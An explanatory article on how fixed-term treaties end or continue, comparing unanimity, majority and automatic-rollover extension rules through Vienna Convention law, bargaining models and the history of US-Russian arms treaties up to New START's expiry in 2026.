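# Decision rules for extending fixed-term treaties: unanimity, majority vote and automatic rollover

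## How a fixed-term treaty ends or continues

A fixed-term treaty ends after a period written into its text unless its extension rule keeps it in force. New START, the nuclear arms treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, had a ten-year term, which the two governments could agree to extend by up to five years. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries give up the right to acquire nuclear weapons, entered into force in 1970 for twenty-five years, and in 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely. Many treaties that protect foreign investors continue automatically for a further period unless one of the two governments objects in time.

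An extension rule sets who has to act, by what date, and what happens if nobody does. Political economists call this default outcome the reversion point. It matters in bargaining because a government that prefers the default can get it by waiting.

### Extending, leaving, suspending and replacing

An extension prolongs the same treaty, with the same obligations, past the end of its term. Under mutual-consent extension, every party has to agree (lawyers call this unanimous extension when there are three or more parties). Under majority extension, a stated majority is enough. In some treaties the vote binds outvoted states, and in others they may leave. Under automatic rollover, which investment lawyers call tacit renewal, the treaty continues unless a party gives notice in time.

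A party stops a rollover by sending a non-renewal notice, a formal statement that its participation will end with the current term. The party need not give a reason, but it usually has to act within a notice window, such as the last year of the term.

Withdrawal means leaving during the term, under an exit clause. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer 2012) defines it as one state's unilateral act of ending its membership, and treats "denunciation", the usual word in older treaties and labor conventions, as a synonym. When a state withdraws from a treaty with many parties, the treaty normally continues for the others, but a bilateral treaty ends for both sides. Most exit clauses require notice, usually of six or twelve months, and few require reasons. Some treaties also have a minimum commitment period, such as the three years in the Paris Agreement on climate change, in which no party may give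 notice. Others have a survival clause, which keeps some obligations in force after the treaty ends. Bilateral investment treaties often protect existing investments for another ten, fifteen or twenty years.

Suppose a treaty has a ten-year term and then renews for five years at a time unless a party objects at least six months before the term ends. Any party may also withdraw at any time on twelve months' notice. A government that wants to leave at the end of year ten can send a non-renewal notice by the middle of that year. A government that decides to leave at the end of year four can send a withdrawal notice then and leave at the end of year five. If a government misses the non-renewal deadline in year ten, the treaty renews for another five years, but the government can still withdraw on twelve months' notice.

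A suspended treaty stays in force, but one or more parties temporarily stop performing it. The fixed term ordinarily keeps running, so the treaty can expire before anyone resumes performance. An escape clause is milder. It lets a party set aside particular obligations in stated circumstances and remain a member.

Parties can also let a treaty expire and replace it with a new one. Cooperation continues, as it does under an extension, but the terms are reopened. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, gives the example of the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas to raise and steady the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted room to increase theirs. A fixed term with renegotiation at the end made a deal possible.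 The parties changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share, which a plain extension would have left unchanged, fell from 39.2 percent under the 1962 agreement to 30.8 percent under the 1983 agreement.

### The general law: Articles 54 and 56

Most of the law on ending treaties is in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force in 1980. States can write their own rules into each treaty, and the Convention mostly covers what they leave out.

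Under Article 54, a treaty can end, or a party can withdraw, in two ways:

- in conformity with the treaty's own provisions;
- with the agreement of every party, at any point in the treaty's life, once the parties have consulted any other contracting states (those that have agreed to join but for which the treaty is not yet in force).

When a fixed term runs out, the treaty ends under its own provisions, so no state has broken a promise or owes the others an explanation. If all the parties agree, they can override almost anything in the text. They can end a twenty-year treaty in its third year, waive a notice period, or prolong a treaty that has no extension clause by amending it. But if a single state announces that it is leaving without meeting the treaty's conditions, the announcement has no legal effect, as Helfer explains, and the state remains a party that may be in breach.

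Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers treaties that have no provision on termination, denunciation or withdrawal. A party may not leave such a treaty unless it can establish that the parties intended to allow it, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A party that leaves on either ground must give at least twelve months' notice.

The article was a compromise within the International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that prepared the Convention. In 1957 Gerald Fitzmaurice proposed that treaties with no terms on ending or withdrawal should last indefinitely unless all parties agreed to end them, with exceptions for alliances and commercial treaties. In 1963 his successor, Humphrey Waldock, proposed sorting treaties by type, so that states could leave trade, alliance and technical cooperation treaties but not those on boundaries, peace or disarmament.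 The final text kept a presumption against exit, and lawyers disagree about when a treaty's "nature" implies a right to leave.

The best-known test came in 1997, when North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, concluded that no party could denounce it. Other human rights treaties of the same period had exit clauses, so the committee reasoned that the omission was not an oversight. The UN Secretary-General, applying Article 54, said North Korea could leave only if every other party consented. Denmark formally refused. North Korea submitted an overdue report under the covenant in 2000, and appears to have accepted that it could not leave. However, several states have left other treaties and international organizations that had no exit clause.

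A fixed term is itself a provision on termination, so on the ordinary reading Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not allow a state to leave a ten-year treaty in its fourth year. If the treaty has no exit clause, that state needs the consent of all parties under Article 54, or one of the special grounds in the Convention, such as a serious breach by another party or a fundamental change of circumstances.

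Every obligation under a treaty applies in full until the end date, including during any notice period. Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties then releases the parties from further performance, but does not affect rights that have already arisen under the treaty. States also remain bound by any duties they have independently under customary international law.

### Five rules for what happens next

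The rules in the table below differ mainly in who carries the burden of acting.

| Rule | Who must act | If nobody acts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual consent | Every party must agree to extend | The treaty ends with its term | New START |
| Majority vote | A stated majority must vote to extend | The treaty ends with its term, unless its text provides a different default | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1995 |
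| Automatic rollover | A party that wants to stop must give notice within the window | The treaty continues for a further period | Many bilateral investment treaties |
| Option to call a review | After a set number of years, a party that wants changes must ask for a conference | The treaty continues unchanged | Antarctic Treaty |
| Consent of designated parties | Certain named or specially qualified parties must agree, often along with a majority of the rest | The decision fails: a treaty that needs extending ends, and one that someone wants to amend stays as it is | Amendments to the UN Charter, which need all five permanent members of the Security Council |

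A treaty can have a review option without an end date, so the option is not strictly an extension rule. The comparison includes it because it gives states a fixed time to reconsider the treaty without putting its existence at risk. Drafters can add designated-party consent to other voting rules, for instance by requiring that the majority voting to extend a treaty include certain named states.

### How common fixed terms are

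Koremenos has also produced the best statistical evidence on treaty design. She drew 234 agreements at random from the United Nations Treaty Series, the UN's published collection of treaties, covering 1925 to 2004. More than two-thirds date from 1970 to 1999. *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy* (Koremenos and Hong, 2012) breaks the sample down into 103 agreements on economics, 43 on the environment, 41 on human rights and 47 on security.

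Most agreements in this sample have a fixed term. Koremenos reports in *The Continent of International Law*, her book on the dataset, that over 80 percent of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones do. She suggests that fixed-term clauses can be seen as deliberate departures from the legal default, under which a treaty with no end date continues indefinitely.

Helfer reports that two-thirds of the 146 agreements Koremenos analyzed in 2005, an earlier and smaller version of the sample, had a fixed term. The share ranged from 44 percent for human rights agreements to nearly 80 percent for economic agreements, with security agreements in between.

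These shares describe treaties in general better than they describe famous ones. Economic agreements make up 44 percent of the larger sample, and most of the agreements in an earlier version were bilateral. The counting method matters too. Koremenos (2009), a working paper with the same title as the later book *The Continent of International Law*, explains that an extended agreement counts once, while a renegotiated agreement counts as a new one. Subjects on which governments sign a new short treaty every few years therefore have more chances of entering the sample than subjects on which they keep extending an old one, which probably raises the fixed-term share somewhat. For example, the United States and Taiwan concluded four separate agreements on surplus farm goods between 1957 and 1967, with a changing list of products.

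States often limit how long their commitments last, and the main reason seems to be uncertainty. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, found that fixed terms are more common where the future is harder to foresee and where the states involved are more averse to risk. An end date protects each side from being stuck with a bargain that has turned bad. It may also make the bargain easier to reach. In the research note *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014), which also used a random sample, agreements without a fixed term took twice as long to negotiate as those with one.

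### An extension rule is not an exit clause

A state may be able to leave a fixed-term treaty before the term ends. That depends on the treaty's exit clause, which most fixed-term treaties have. The extension rule governs only what happens when the term runs out. New START had a ten-year term that the two sides could extend and a clause that let either side withdraw before the term ended.

Most fixed-term treaties also appear to allow withdrawal. In the chapter *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, Koremenos (2016) reports that 70 percent of the 234 agreements have withdrawal provisions. If the earlier finding that two-thirds have a fixed term holds for this larger sample, then out of every 100 agreements about 67 have a fixed term and 30 have no withdrawal clause. Even if all 30 were among the 67, the other 37 fixed-term agreements, a majority, would have a withdrawal clause. The true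 overlap is probably larger. Helfer notes that many bilateral treaties combine an initial term, which the parties may extend expressly or tacitly, with a right to terminate on notice. Only 13 of the 234 agreements, about 6 percent, have no fixed term, no withdrawal provision and no escape clause.

The overlap is weakest in security agreements. In 2010, Koremenos and a co-author studied a version of the sample with 142 agreements and found that more than half of the security agreements had no exit clause. The extension rule matters much more in a fixed-term treaty without an exit clause, because a state can lawfully leave only when the term ends, unless the other parties consent or one of the Convention's special grounds applies.

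Some exit clauses work much like automatic rollover. Helfer's survey of these clauses includes a type that permits denunciation only at fixed intervals, so a state that lets one date pass must wait for the next. Labor conventions commonly allow a state to give notice only during one year in every ten. These conventions have no expiry date, but a government that misses its year is in effect bound for a new ten-year term.

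## The default outcome and who holds the veto

Any party to a treaty can refuse a proposal, but the bargaining power this gives it depends on the default outcome. A government can ask for something in return for its signature if the treaty would lapse without it, but not if the treaty would stay in force anyway.

### The agenda-setting model

The idea comes from research on local votes over public spending. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modeled a town in which one body, such as a school administration, writes the budget proposal. This agenda setter wants to spend as much as it can. Voters can only accept or reject the proposal. If they reject it, spending goes to a level that the law fixes in advance, such as zero or last year's budget. Romer and Rosenthal called this level the status quo or fall-back position, and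 in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979) they called it the reversion point.

Each voter has an ideal level of spending and likes a budget less the further it is from that ideal. Voters approve any proposal they like at least as much as the fall-back. The setter knows what the voters want and proposes the largest budget that at least half of them will accept.

Suppose three voters want to spend 80, 100 and 120, and each dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the fall-back is zero, the voter who wants 100 will accept anything up to 200, which is no further from 100 than zero is. The voter who wants 120 will accept even more, so a budget of 200 passes two to one. If the fall-back is 80, the middle voter accepts nothing above 120, so that is the most the setter can get. If the fall-back is 100, no increase passes. Raising the fall-back from zero to 100 therefore cuts the budget from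 200 to 100, even though the voters' preferences stay the same.

Romer and Rosenthal wrote of the setter's take-it-or-leave-it offer: "The worse the status quo, the greater this threat". In one of their examples, a highway department asks voters to pay for a new bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more money voters will approve for the new one, although a cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same new bridge whatever the state of the old one.

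Before 1987, Oregon's school districts needed voters' approval for their operating levies, and the budget after a rejection was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed districts at least the previous year's spending in nominal terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that the safety net sharply limited districts' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with a low one.

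Romer and Rosenthal also warned about sunset laws, under which government programs end unless the legislature renews them. The US Congress was then considering a bill to review programs from a zero base every five years, in the hope of removing wasteful ones. Romer and Rosenthal thought the bill could strengthen some agencies, because an agency whose program nobody wants to lose can ask for more when the alternative is nothing. Fixed-term treaties are similar, so an expiry date does not always weaken the party that wants the treaty to continue. The effect depends on who writes the offer and who would suffer more from a lapse.

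### From voters to treaty parties

Unlike these voters, treaty parties bargain over the proposal, since usually no single government controls it. They can also compensate one another with money, trade concessions or promises on other subjects. If extension requires mutual consent, the terms have to satisfy every party, including the one that minds a lapse least. If it requires only a majority, the most reluctant party may get nothing.

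An illustrative example has two states, L and B. L, the leading state, would gain more in relative terms if the treaty's limits disappeared, while B depends more on the treaty. Continuing the treaty is worth 2 to L and 6 to B, for a total of 8. Letting it lapse is worth 0 to both.

Suppose the treaty lapses unless both states sign an extension. Each gets 0 without an agreement, so they negotiate over the full 8 that the extension is worth, 6 to B and 2 to L. If they bargain as equals, each ends up with 4, so B pays L 2 for its signature.

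Now suppose the treaty continues automatically if the parties reach no agreement. L then gets 2 and B gets 6. No deal could raise the total above 8, so they have nothing to bargain over and B pays L nothing. The treaty survives with the same obligations under both rules, but under the lapse rule L ends up with 2 more and B with 2 less.

The equal split is an assumption. If L could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, like the agenda setter, it could charge B almost 6, which is everything B gains from the treaty. If B made the offer, it could charge L almost 2, because L also loses if the treaty lapses. The payment of 2 from B to L is halfway between these extremes.

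Both sides have a reason to wait because making the last offer is so valuable. The economists Simsek and Yildiz describe the deadline effect, in which bargainers agree only at the last minute, as one of the best-established patterns in bargaining research. A treaty that lapses by default, as New START did, creates such a deadline at the end of each term, and the parties may miss it.

### When a state would rather leave

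In that example L wanted the treaty to continue and used the deadline to get better terms. A leading state may instead want to be free of the treaty. Let G be L's gain from this. L leaves if G is larger than the smallest loss it would take from any of the ways out.

Suppose that L loses 1 by refusing to renew, 3 by sending a non-renewal notice and 8 by withdrawing. These numbers are illustrative too, and the real losses vary by treaty, but the order is plausible. When a state refuses to renew, the treaty ends on a date that everyone accepted at the start. A state that sends a non-renewal notice has to act before a deadline, and the others can see who stopped the treaty. A state that withdraws leaves during a term the others were relying on.

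| Rule | Cheapest way out for L | G = 2 | G = 5 | G = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual consent | Refuse to renew (1) | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| Automatic rollover | Non-renewal notice (3) | Stays | Leaves | Leaves |
| Withdrawal only | Withdraw (8) | Stays | Stays | Leaves |

The last row covers a treaty with an exit clause and no end date. It also covers a treaty that a majority can extend over L's objection, because voting against the extension does not release L.

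The rule matters only when G is between 1 and 8, the lowest and highest costs of exit. Below 1, L stays under any rule, and above 8 it leaves under any rule. If withdrawing cost L only 2, the range would shrink to between 1 and 2, and L would not use a non-renewal notice, which costs 3.

An approaching expiry can also keep a state in a treaty for longer, because the easier exits open only near the end of a term. Suppose L is in the fourth year of a ten-year treaty that needs mutual consent to continue, and finds that G is 5. L would lose more than it gained by withdrawing, so it waits six years and then lets the treaty lapse. If G is 10, withdrawing at once leaves L with a net gain of 2, while waiting leaves it with 9. L will therefore wait unless it would lose more than 7 from six more years under the treaty. If G were 10 and the treaty had no end date, L would withdraw in year four.

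The table assumes that B offers L nothing to stay. Suppose instead that B can pay L, and that the treaty is worth 6 to B and ends for both states if L leaves. With G at 5 and renewal by mutual consent, L gains a net 4 by refusing to renew. B must therefore pay at least 4 to keep L in and will pay up to 6, so equal bargaining sets the price at 5. Under automatic rollover, L's net gain from leaving is only 2, and the price falls to 4. If L can leave only by withdrawing, it would lose 3 by doing so, and B needs to pay nothing. With G at 10, L's net gain from leaving is 9 under mutual consent and 7 under rollover, both more than B will pay. If withdrawal is the only way out, the net gain is 2, and B can still keep L in for 4.

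The prospect of exit also affects how much states promise. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit*, a CESifo working paper, models countries that are unsure about their future domestic politics. That uncertainty makes cooperation attractive, but it also creates a chance that a country will renege. In the model, the possibility of exit lowers the best initial level of cooperation. Full cooperation is never the best choice, and some chance of exit always remains.

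### Why governments accept fixed terms anyway

A state in B's position does worse when the treaty lapses by default, yet most agreements have a fixed term. Koremenos notes that fixed terms seem to contradict a common view in international relations, that states make their promises credible by binding themselves. She explains that governments often do not know how an agreement will turn out.

Koremenos's *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) models two states that learn what an agreement is worth only by living under it. They settle on a division of the expected gains, then choose between one two-period agreement and two one-period agreements with a renegotiation in between.

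Suppose the gain in each period is 8 and the states intend to split it evenly, but the agreement actually gives one side 6 and the other 2, and neither knows in advance which side it will be. Under a single two-period agreement, the lucky side ends with 12 and the unlucky side with 4. If the states renegotiate after the first period and restore the even split, they end with 10 and 6. Each can expect 8 on average either way, but the second arrangement is less risky, so a state that dislikes risk prefers it as long as renegotiating does not use up too much of the gain.

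This option becomes more attractive as the division of gains becomes more uncertain. "Noise", Koremenos's term for changes in outcomes that the agreement did not cause, reduces its appeal. If a good harvest could explain the 6 and the 2 as well as the agreement could, the parties learn little from the first period. In the full version of the model, the states choose between a permanent agreement and a fixed-term agreement followed by a permanent one, since they may eventually learn enough to stop reopening the terms. Koremenos argues that the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty faced this kind of uncertainty and adopted the solution her model predicts.

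In the model, however, renegotiation reflects what the parties have learned but not changes in their bargaining power. This omission is important for a leading state, because if L has grown much stronger during the term, it can use the expiry date to ask for more than a correction of the original bargain.

In her 2005 article, Koremenos shifted her focus from learning to insurance. Events outside governments' control can make a good agreement bad after it is signed, and a state that fears this may refuse to sign without an end date. Her random sample supported the model's predictions about uncertainty and risk aversion, and its prediction that states use fixed terms less when they are costly.

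Such a test depends on how researchers measure uncertainty. A coder who has just read that an agreement lasts five years may be more likely to call its subject unpredictable. For the 234-agreement sample, Koremenos therefore had one group of coders assess the problems the states faced and another code the clauses they wrote. The first group found high uncertainty in 60 percent of the agreements.

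The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 shows why a government might sign only a temporary commitment. The United States feared that unstable coffee prices would wreck Latin American economies during the Cold War, so it accepted export quotas that went against its free-market principles. Koremenos thinks the United States probably would not have joined a permanent agreement. She also argues that a long treaty may be shallow, since governments can easily sign an indefinite treaty that requires little change in their behavior.

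A fixed term may also bring the parties to agreement sooner. The theory is in Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), which models cooperation in two phases. States first bargain over the terms, then carry out the deal in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side gains by cheating today but may lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. When the future matters a lot to both sides, they have less reason to cheat, so the deal is easier to enforce. But they will also live with the terms for longer, so each has more reason to hold out for better ones.

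Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff tested this prediction in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* and found, in a random sample, that negotiations took twice as long without a fixed term. They advise negotiators to include an end date if they want a quick agreement, and to leave it out if they want a durable one and can accept the delay.

The agreements were sampled at random, but their end dates were not randomly assigned. Governments may choose short terms for simple subjects that they would have settled quickly anyway. The sample also leaves out failed negotiations, since it includes only concluded agreements. And the parties may lose some of the time they saved at the start when they have to bargain again at the end of the term.

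### The EU's sanctions on Russia

Defaults work the same way outside treaty law. The European Union froze the assets of Russia's central bank after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Kreilinger (2025), in *Article 122 TFEU*, explains that all 27 member states had to agree every six months to extend the freeze and the other sanctions. If one had refused, the freeze would have lapsed and Russia could have taken its money back. This gave governments critical of the sanctions a chance to bargain twice a year. The German broadcaster ntv, in *EU verlängert Russland-Sanktionen erstmals um zwölf Monate* (2026), said this created potential for blackmail.

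On December 12, 2025, the Council of the EU changed the legal basis of the freeze to Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows economic emergency measures by qualified majority. That normally means 55 percent of member states with at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Hungary and Slovakia could no longer block the freeze alone.

The new regulation does not need to be renewed every six months. The European Commission, the EU's executive, reviews it every year, with the first review due by December 31, 2026. The freeze ends only if the Commission proposes ending it and the Council agrees, again by qualified majority. The regulation also requires that Russia first stop the war, pay reparations to Ukraine and no longer pose a serious risk to the EU's economy. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) points out that the assets stay frozen even if the EU ends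 its sanctions on sectors of the Russian economy.

Before the change, one government could end the freeze by voting no. Ending it now requires a qualified majority, so a large enough minority can keep it in place.

Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, called the method unlawful. Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta reportedly put on record that it should not become a precedent for avoiding unanimity in foreign policy. *From Security to Economics* (2025), a legal commentary on Verfassungsblog, argued that the freeze was still mainly foreign policy and that the EU had exceeded its powers. Kreilinger warned that countries that opposed the move might use their vetoes more often on decisions that still require unanimity.

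The EU could change the default without unanimity because its founding treaties already contained a second procedure. Ordinary treaties seldom have one, so their parties normally need one another's consent to rewrite the extension rule, including the consent of any state that benefits from the existing rule.

Unanimity still applies to the EU's other sanctions on Russia. In June 2026, after a change of government in Hungary, EU leaders agreed for the first time to extend the sectoral sanctions by twelve months instead of six. According to Teraz.sk's *Lídri EÚ sa dohodli na predĺžení sankcií voči Rusku o 12 mesiacov* (2026), the summit also produced the first unanimous conclusions on Ukraine since March 2025, when Orbán refused to sign. The twelve-month term halves the opportunities for a veto, but the sanctions still lapse if one country refuses to renew them.

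In early September 2026, Slovakia rejected a twelve-month extension of the EU's separate sanctions on individuals, which were due to lapse on September 15. The EU had been renewing them for six months at a time and wanted a longer period to avoid the regular renegotiations, BlackSeaNews reported in *ЄС не зміг домовитися про продовження санкцій проти Росії*. On September 14, the EU extended them by seven days to look for another solution, according to HNonline's *EÚ predĺžila sankcie proti ruským občanom o sedem dní* (2026).

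## Strategic arms treaties from SALT I to New START: extension only if both sides agree

The United States and Russia have never had a limit on their long-range nuclear weapons that would continue by default. Between 1972 and 2010 they signed six agreements on "strategic" arms, meaning missiles and bombers that can reach the other country's territory (the Soviet Union signed the first three). Five had end dates, after which the limits could continue only if both governments acted to keep them. The other, START II of 1993, would have lasted only as long as START I, and it never entered into force.

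### The five duration clauses

The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972, a product of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of launchers for land-based and submarine-launched missiles, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I (Interim Agreement)* (2022). Under Article VIII, the agreement would last five years unless a fuller agreement replaced it sooner. It had no extension clause, only a promise to keep negotiating. Either side could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its supreme interests.

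SALT II, the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1979), limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, a limit that fell to 2,250 from the start of 1981. Article XIX ended the treaty on December 31, 1985. The treaty again had no extension clause, and the parties stated only that they aimed to have a successor ready well before 1985.

START I, signed in 1991, was the first of these treaties with a real extension rule. It allowed each side 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, according to the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*. Article XVII set a term of fifteen years and required the parties to meet at least a year before the treaty expired to consider an extension. If they agreed, they could extend it by five years at a time, any number of times.

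The Moscow Treaty of 2002 required each side to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 strategic warheads by December 31, 2012, the day the treaty expired. Without an extension, the limit would have bound the two countries for only one day. The treaty text, which Outlook India published, allowed extension "by agreement of the Parties" and set no limit on how long an extension could last. Either side could withdraw on three months' notice without giving a reason.

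New START, signed in 2010, returned to a ten-year term. Under Article XIV of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, a later agreement could replace the treaty sooner. If either side raised the question of extension, both had to "jointly consider the matter", but neither had to agree to extend. The treaty also introduced a cap on any extension of "no more than five years". Withdrawal required three months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events behind it.

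| Treaty | Term | Extension rule | Withdrawal notice | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement (1972) | Five years from October 3, 1972 | None | Six months, with reasons | Lapsed in 1977; both sides kept to it informally |
| SALT II (1979) | To December 31, 1985 | None | Six months, with reasons | Never entered into force; both sides broadly kept to it until 1986 |
| START I (1991) | Fifteen years from December 5, 1994 | Five years at a time, by agreement, any number of times | Six months, with reasons | Lapsed on December 5, 2009 |
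| Moscow Treaty (2002) | To December 31, 2012 | By agreement, no stated length | Three months, no reasons | New START replaced it on February 5, 2011 |
| New START (2010) | Ten years from February 5, 2011 | By agreement, at most five years | Three months, with reasons | Extended in 2021; lapsed on February 5, 2026 |

### Three end dates without a successor

Negotiators failed to replace the SALT I Interim Agreement within its five-year term. President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed on the outline of a successor at Vladivostok in November 1974, with an equal ceiling of 2,400 missiles and bombers. The encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* explains that President Jimmy Carter's attempt in March 1977 to replace this outline with deeper cuts failed because it abandoned the earlier basis for agreement. The Interim Agreement was due to lapse on October 3, 1977.

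In September 1977 the United States and the Soviet Union announced separately that each would do nothing inconsistent with the expiring SALT I Interim Agreement as long as the other showed similar restraint. These were parallel policy statements, not an extension. Congress had approved the original agreement by joint resolution in 1972, but the Carter administration did not ask it to approve the U.S. statement. Restraint was fairly easy to promise because the limits were modest and both sides expected SALT II to replace them soon.

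SALT II never entered into force, so it could not be extended. Carter asked the Senate to put off considering the treaty in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the Senate never voted on it. Each government nevertheless said that it would not undercut the treaty if the other did not. The treaty would have expired on December 31, 1985, but the United States stayed within its main limits until November 1986, when it deployed one more bomber with cruise missiles than SALT II allowed. President Ronald Reagan had announced six months earlier that the treaty would no longer guide American decisions.

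START I expired on December 5, 2009, without the parties using its extension clause. An extension would have required the agreement of five states, because Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had become parties after the Soviet Union broke up. The parties held the required meeting in November 2008, but the United States and Russia both wanted a different treaty. Negotiations on it began in 2009 and had not finished when START I expired. On December 4, the two presidents said in a joint statement that they would continue to work together in the spirit of START I.

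The Moscow Treaty was still in force, but its warhead limit did not apply until the end of 2012, so no treaty capped either side's deployed warheads at that point. Liang and Kimball (2026) point out in *New START on the Brink* that the Moscow Treaty had no new verification provisions, so inspections and data exchanges stopped when START I expired. They resumed only after New START entered into force, fourteen months later. In June 2010 General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American strategic forces, told Congress that without the new treaty "we have no insight into what they're doing".

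These three lapses did less damage than the clauses alone would suggest, apparently because both governments wanted limits to continue in each case. In 1977 and 2009, they were also already negotiating a successor treaty.

### The extension of 2021

New START's ten-year term was due to end on February 5, 2021. Russia had offered since late 2019 to extend the treaty without conditions. The first Trump administration initially sought a three-way negotiation with China instead, but China refused to take part.

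In the last months of 2020 the administration offered a short extension in return for new verification measures and a freeze on warheads, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The freeze would have covered all warheads, including the short-range weapons that no treaty had counted. Russia rejected this package. On October 16 President Vladimir Putin proposed a one-year extension without conditions, which the White House called a non-starter. Four days later the Russian foreign ministry offered to freeze warhead numbers for that year as a political commitment, provided that the United States asked for nothing more. Washington wanted the freeze verified, and the talks stalled over this.

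The administration wanted something in return for its signature, as in the bargaining example in the previous section. But Russia had a reason to wait. Joe Biden, who won the November presidential election, had promised during the campaign to extend the treaty and would take office sixteen days before it expired. Threatening to let a treaty lapse gives a government little leverage if the other side expects it to be out of office by the deadline.

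Biden and Putin agreed on the full five years in late January, and the extension took effect on February 3, two days before the treaty would have expired. The Biden administration extended the treaty by exchanging diplomatic notes, without a new Senate vote, because the Senate had already approved Article XIV, which allowed an extension of up to five years, when it approved the treaty in 2010. Russia treated the extension as an agreement that needed its own federal law. Putin sent the bill to parliament on January 26, both chambers passed it the next day, and he signed it on January 29.

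That speed was possible because the Kremlin controls the parliament. In a country with a slower or more independent legislature, an extension agreed ten days before the deadline could easily have come too late. In practice, mutual consent requires the approval of every institution that either side's domestic law specifies, and the treaty can expire while they deliberate.

### Russia's suspension in 2023

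On February 21, 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. He said Russia could not ignore the nuclear weapons of NATO as a whole (Associated Press, *Russia cannot ignore NATO nuclear capability, Putin says*, 2023). Liang and Kimball record two conditions for resuming participation: the United States had to end its support for Ukraine, and France and the United Kingdom had to join arms control talks.

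Russia formally notified the United States on February 28 that it would stop data exchanges and on-site inspections, and the United States responded by withholding its own data. Inspections had already been on hold since 2020, when both sides paused them because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Before that there had been eighteen a year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026). In June 2023 the Biden administration offered talks without preconditions on what might follow the treaty (Madhani, *White House wants to engage Russia on nuclear arms control post-treaty*, 2023), but no negotiation came of it.

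New START has no clause on suspension, and the State Department called Russia's suspension legally invalid. Withdrawal would have been lawful, but it would have ended the treaty for both sides within three months and freed the United States from the warhead limit. By suspending instead, Russia avoided inspections while saying it would keep to the central limits, and it could expect the United States to keep to them too.

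Russia seems largely to have kept to the New START limits. In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia was probably close to the limit on deployed warheads during much of 2024 and may have exceeded it by a small number at times. The department also had "high confidence" that there was no large-scale activity above the limits. The Federation of American Scientists notes that this judgment rested on satellites and other intelligence, because inspectors had not been on Russian bases for years.

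The treaty's term kept running during the suspension, so its last three years passed with the limits still in place but no inspections and no talks on a successor. By then, some American critics were calling the treaty a "zombie".

### Expiry on February 5, 2026

By 2025 the two governments had no extension of New START left to agree on. Trump, back in office, seemed to regret that the treaty would soon expire. In July 2025 he told a Russian reporter that it was not an agreement "you want expiring", according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump, Putin Signal Arms Control Interest*.

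On September 22, 2025, Putin said that Russia was ready to observe the treaty's central limits for one year after expiry if the United States acted "in a similar spirit". The offer did not include inspections or data exchanges. It resembled the parallel statements of 1977, except that nobody was negotiating a successor. Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea. His government did not formally reply, and the Russian foreign ministry confirmed on February 4, 2026 that it had received no reply.

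The treaty lapsed the next day, and that same day Trump called on social media for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". Officials from both countries, meeting in Abu Dhabi, reportedly discussed an informal understanding to keep the limits for six months. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Kremlin's spokesman confirmed these discussions and that American officials did not. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) calls the understanding a reported handshake deal not to do anything drastic. Neither president is known to have approved it.

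New START had no survival clause, so the promise not to interfere with the other side's monitoring satellites and the joint commission that dealt with disputes ended that day, along with the warhead ceiling. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that if an early-warning satellite is blinded, analysts could now suspect that an attack is under way.

No treaty in force limited either side's long-range missiles and bombers between October 1977, when the SALT I Interim Agreement lapsed, and December 1994, when START I entered into force; SALT II never did. The Federation of American Scientists was therefore not strictly correct to write that 2026 was the first time since 1972 without a treaty-bound cap on strategic weapons. Unlike in the earlier period, though, in 2026 there was no negotiation or clear mutual promise to fill the gap.

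### What each side has said and done since

Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament on February 11 that Russia would respect the old limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. He added that there was reason to believe the United States was in no hurry to exceed them.

The United States argued that New START had been the wrong treaty. Thomas DiNanno, the undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on February 6 that Russia's lead in short-range nuclear weapons, which New START did not cover, put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage". He wanted a new agreement to cover all Russian nuclear weapons and to address China's growing arsenal. He also said the United States could deploy warheads it held in reserve if the president decided to. China's disarmament ambassador replied that China would not join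 such negotiations at this stage, and urged Washington to accept the Russian offer.

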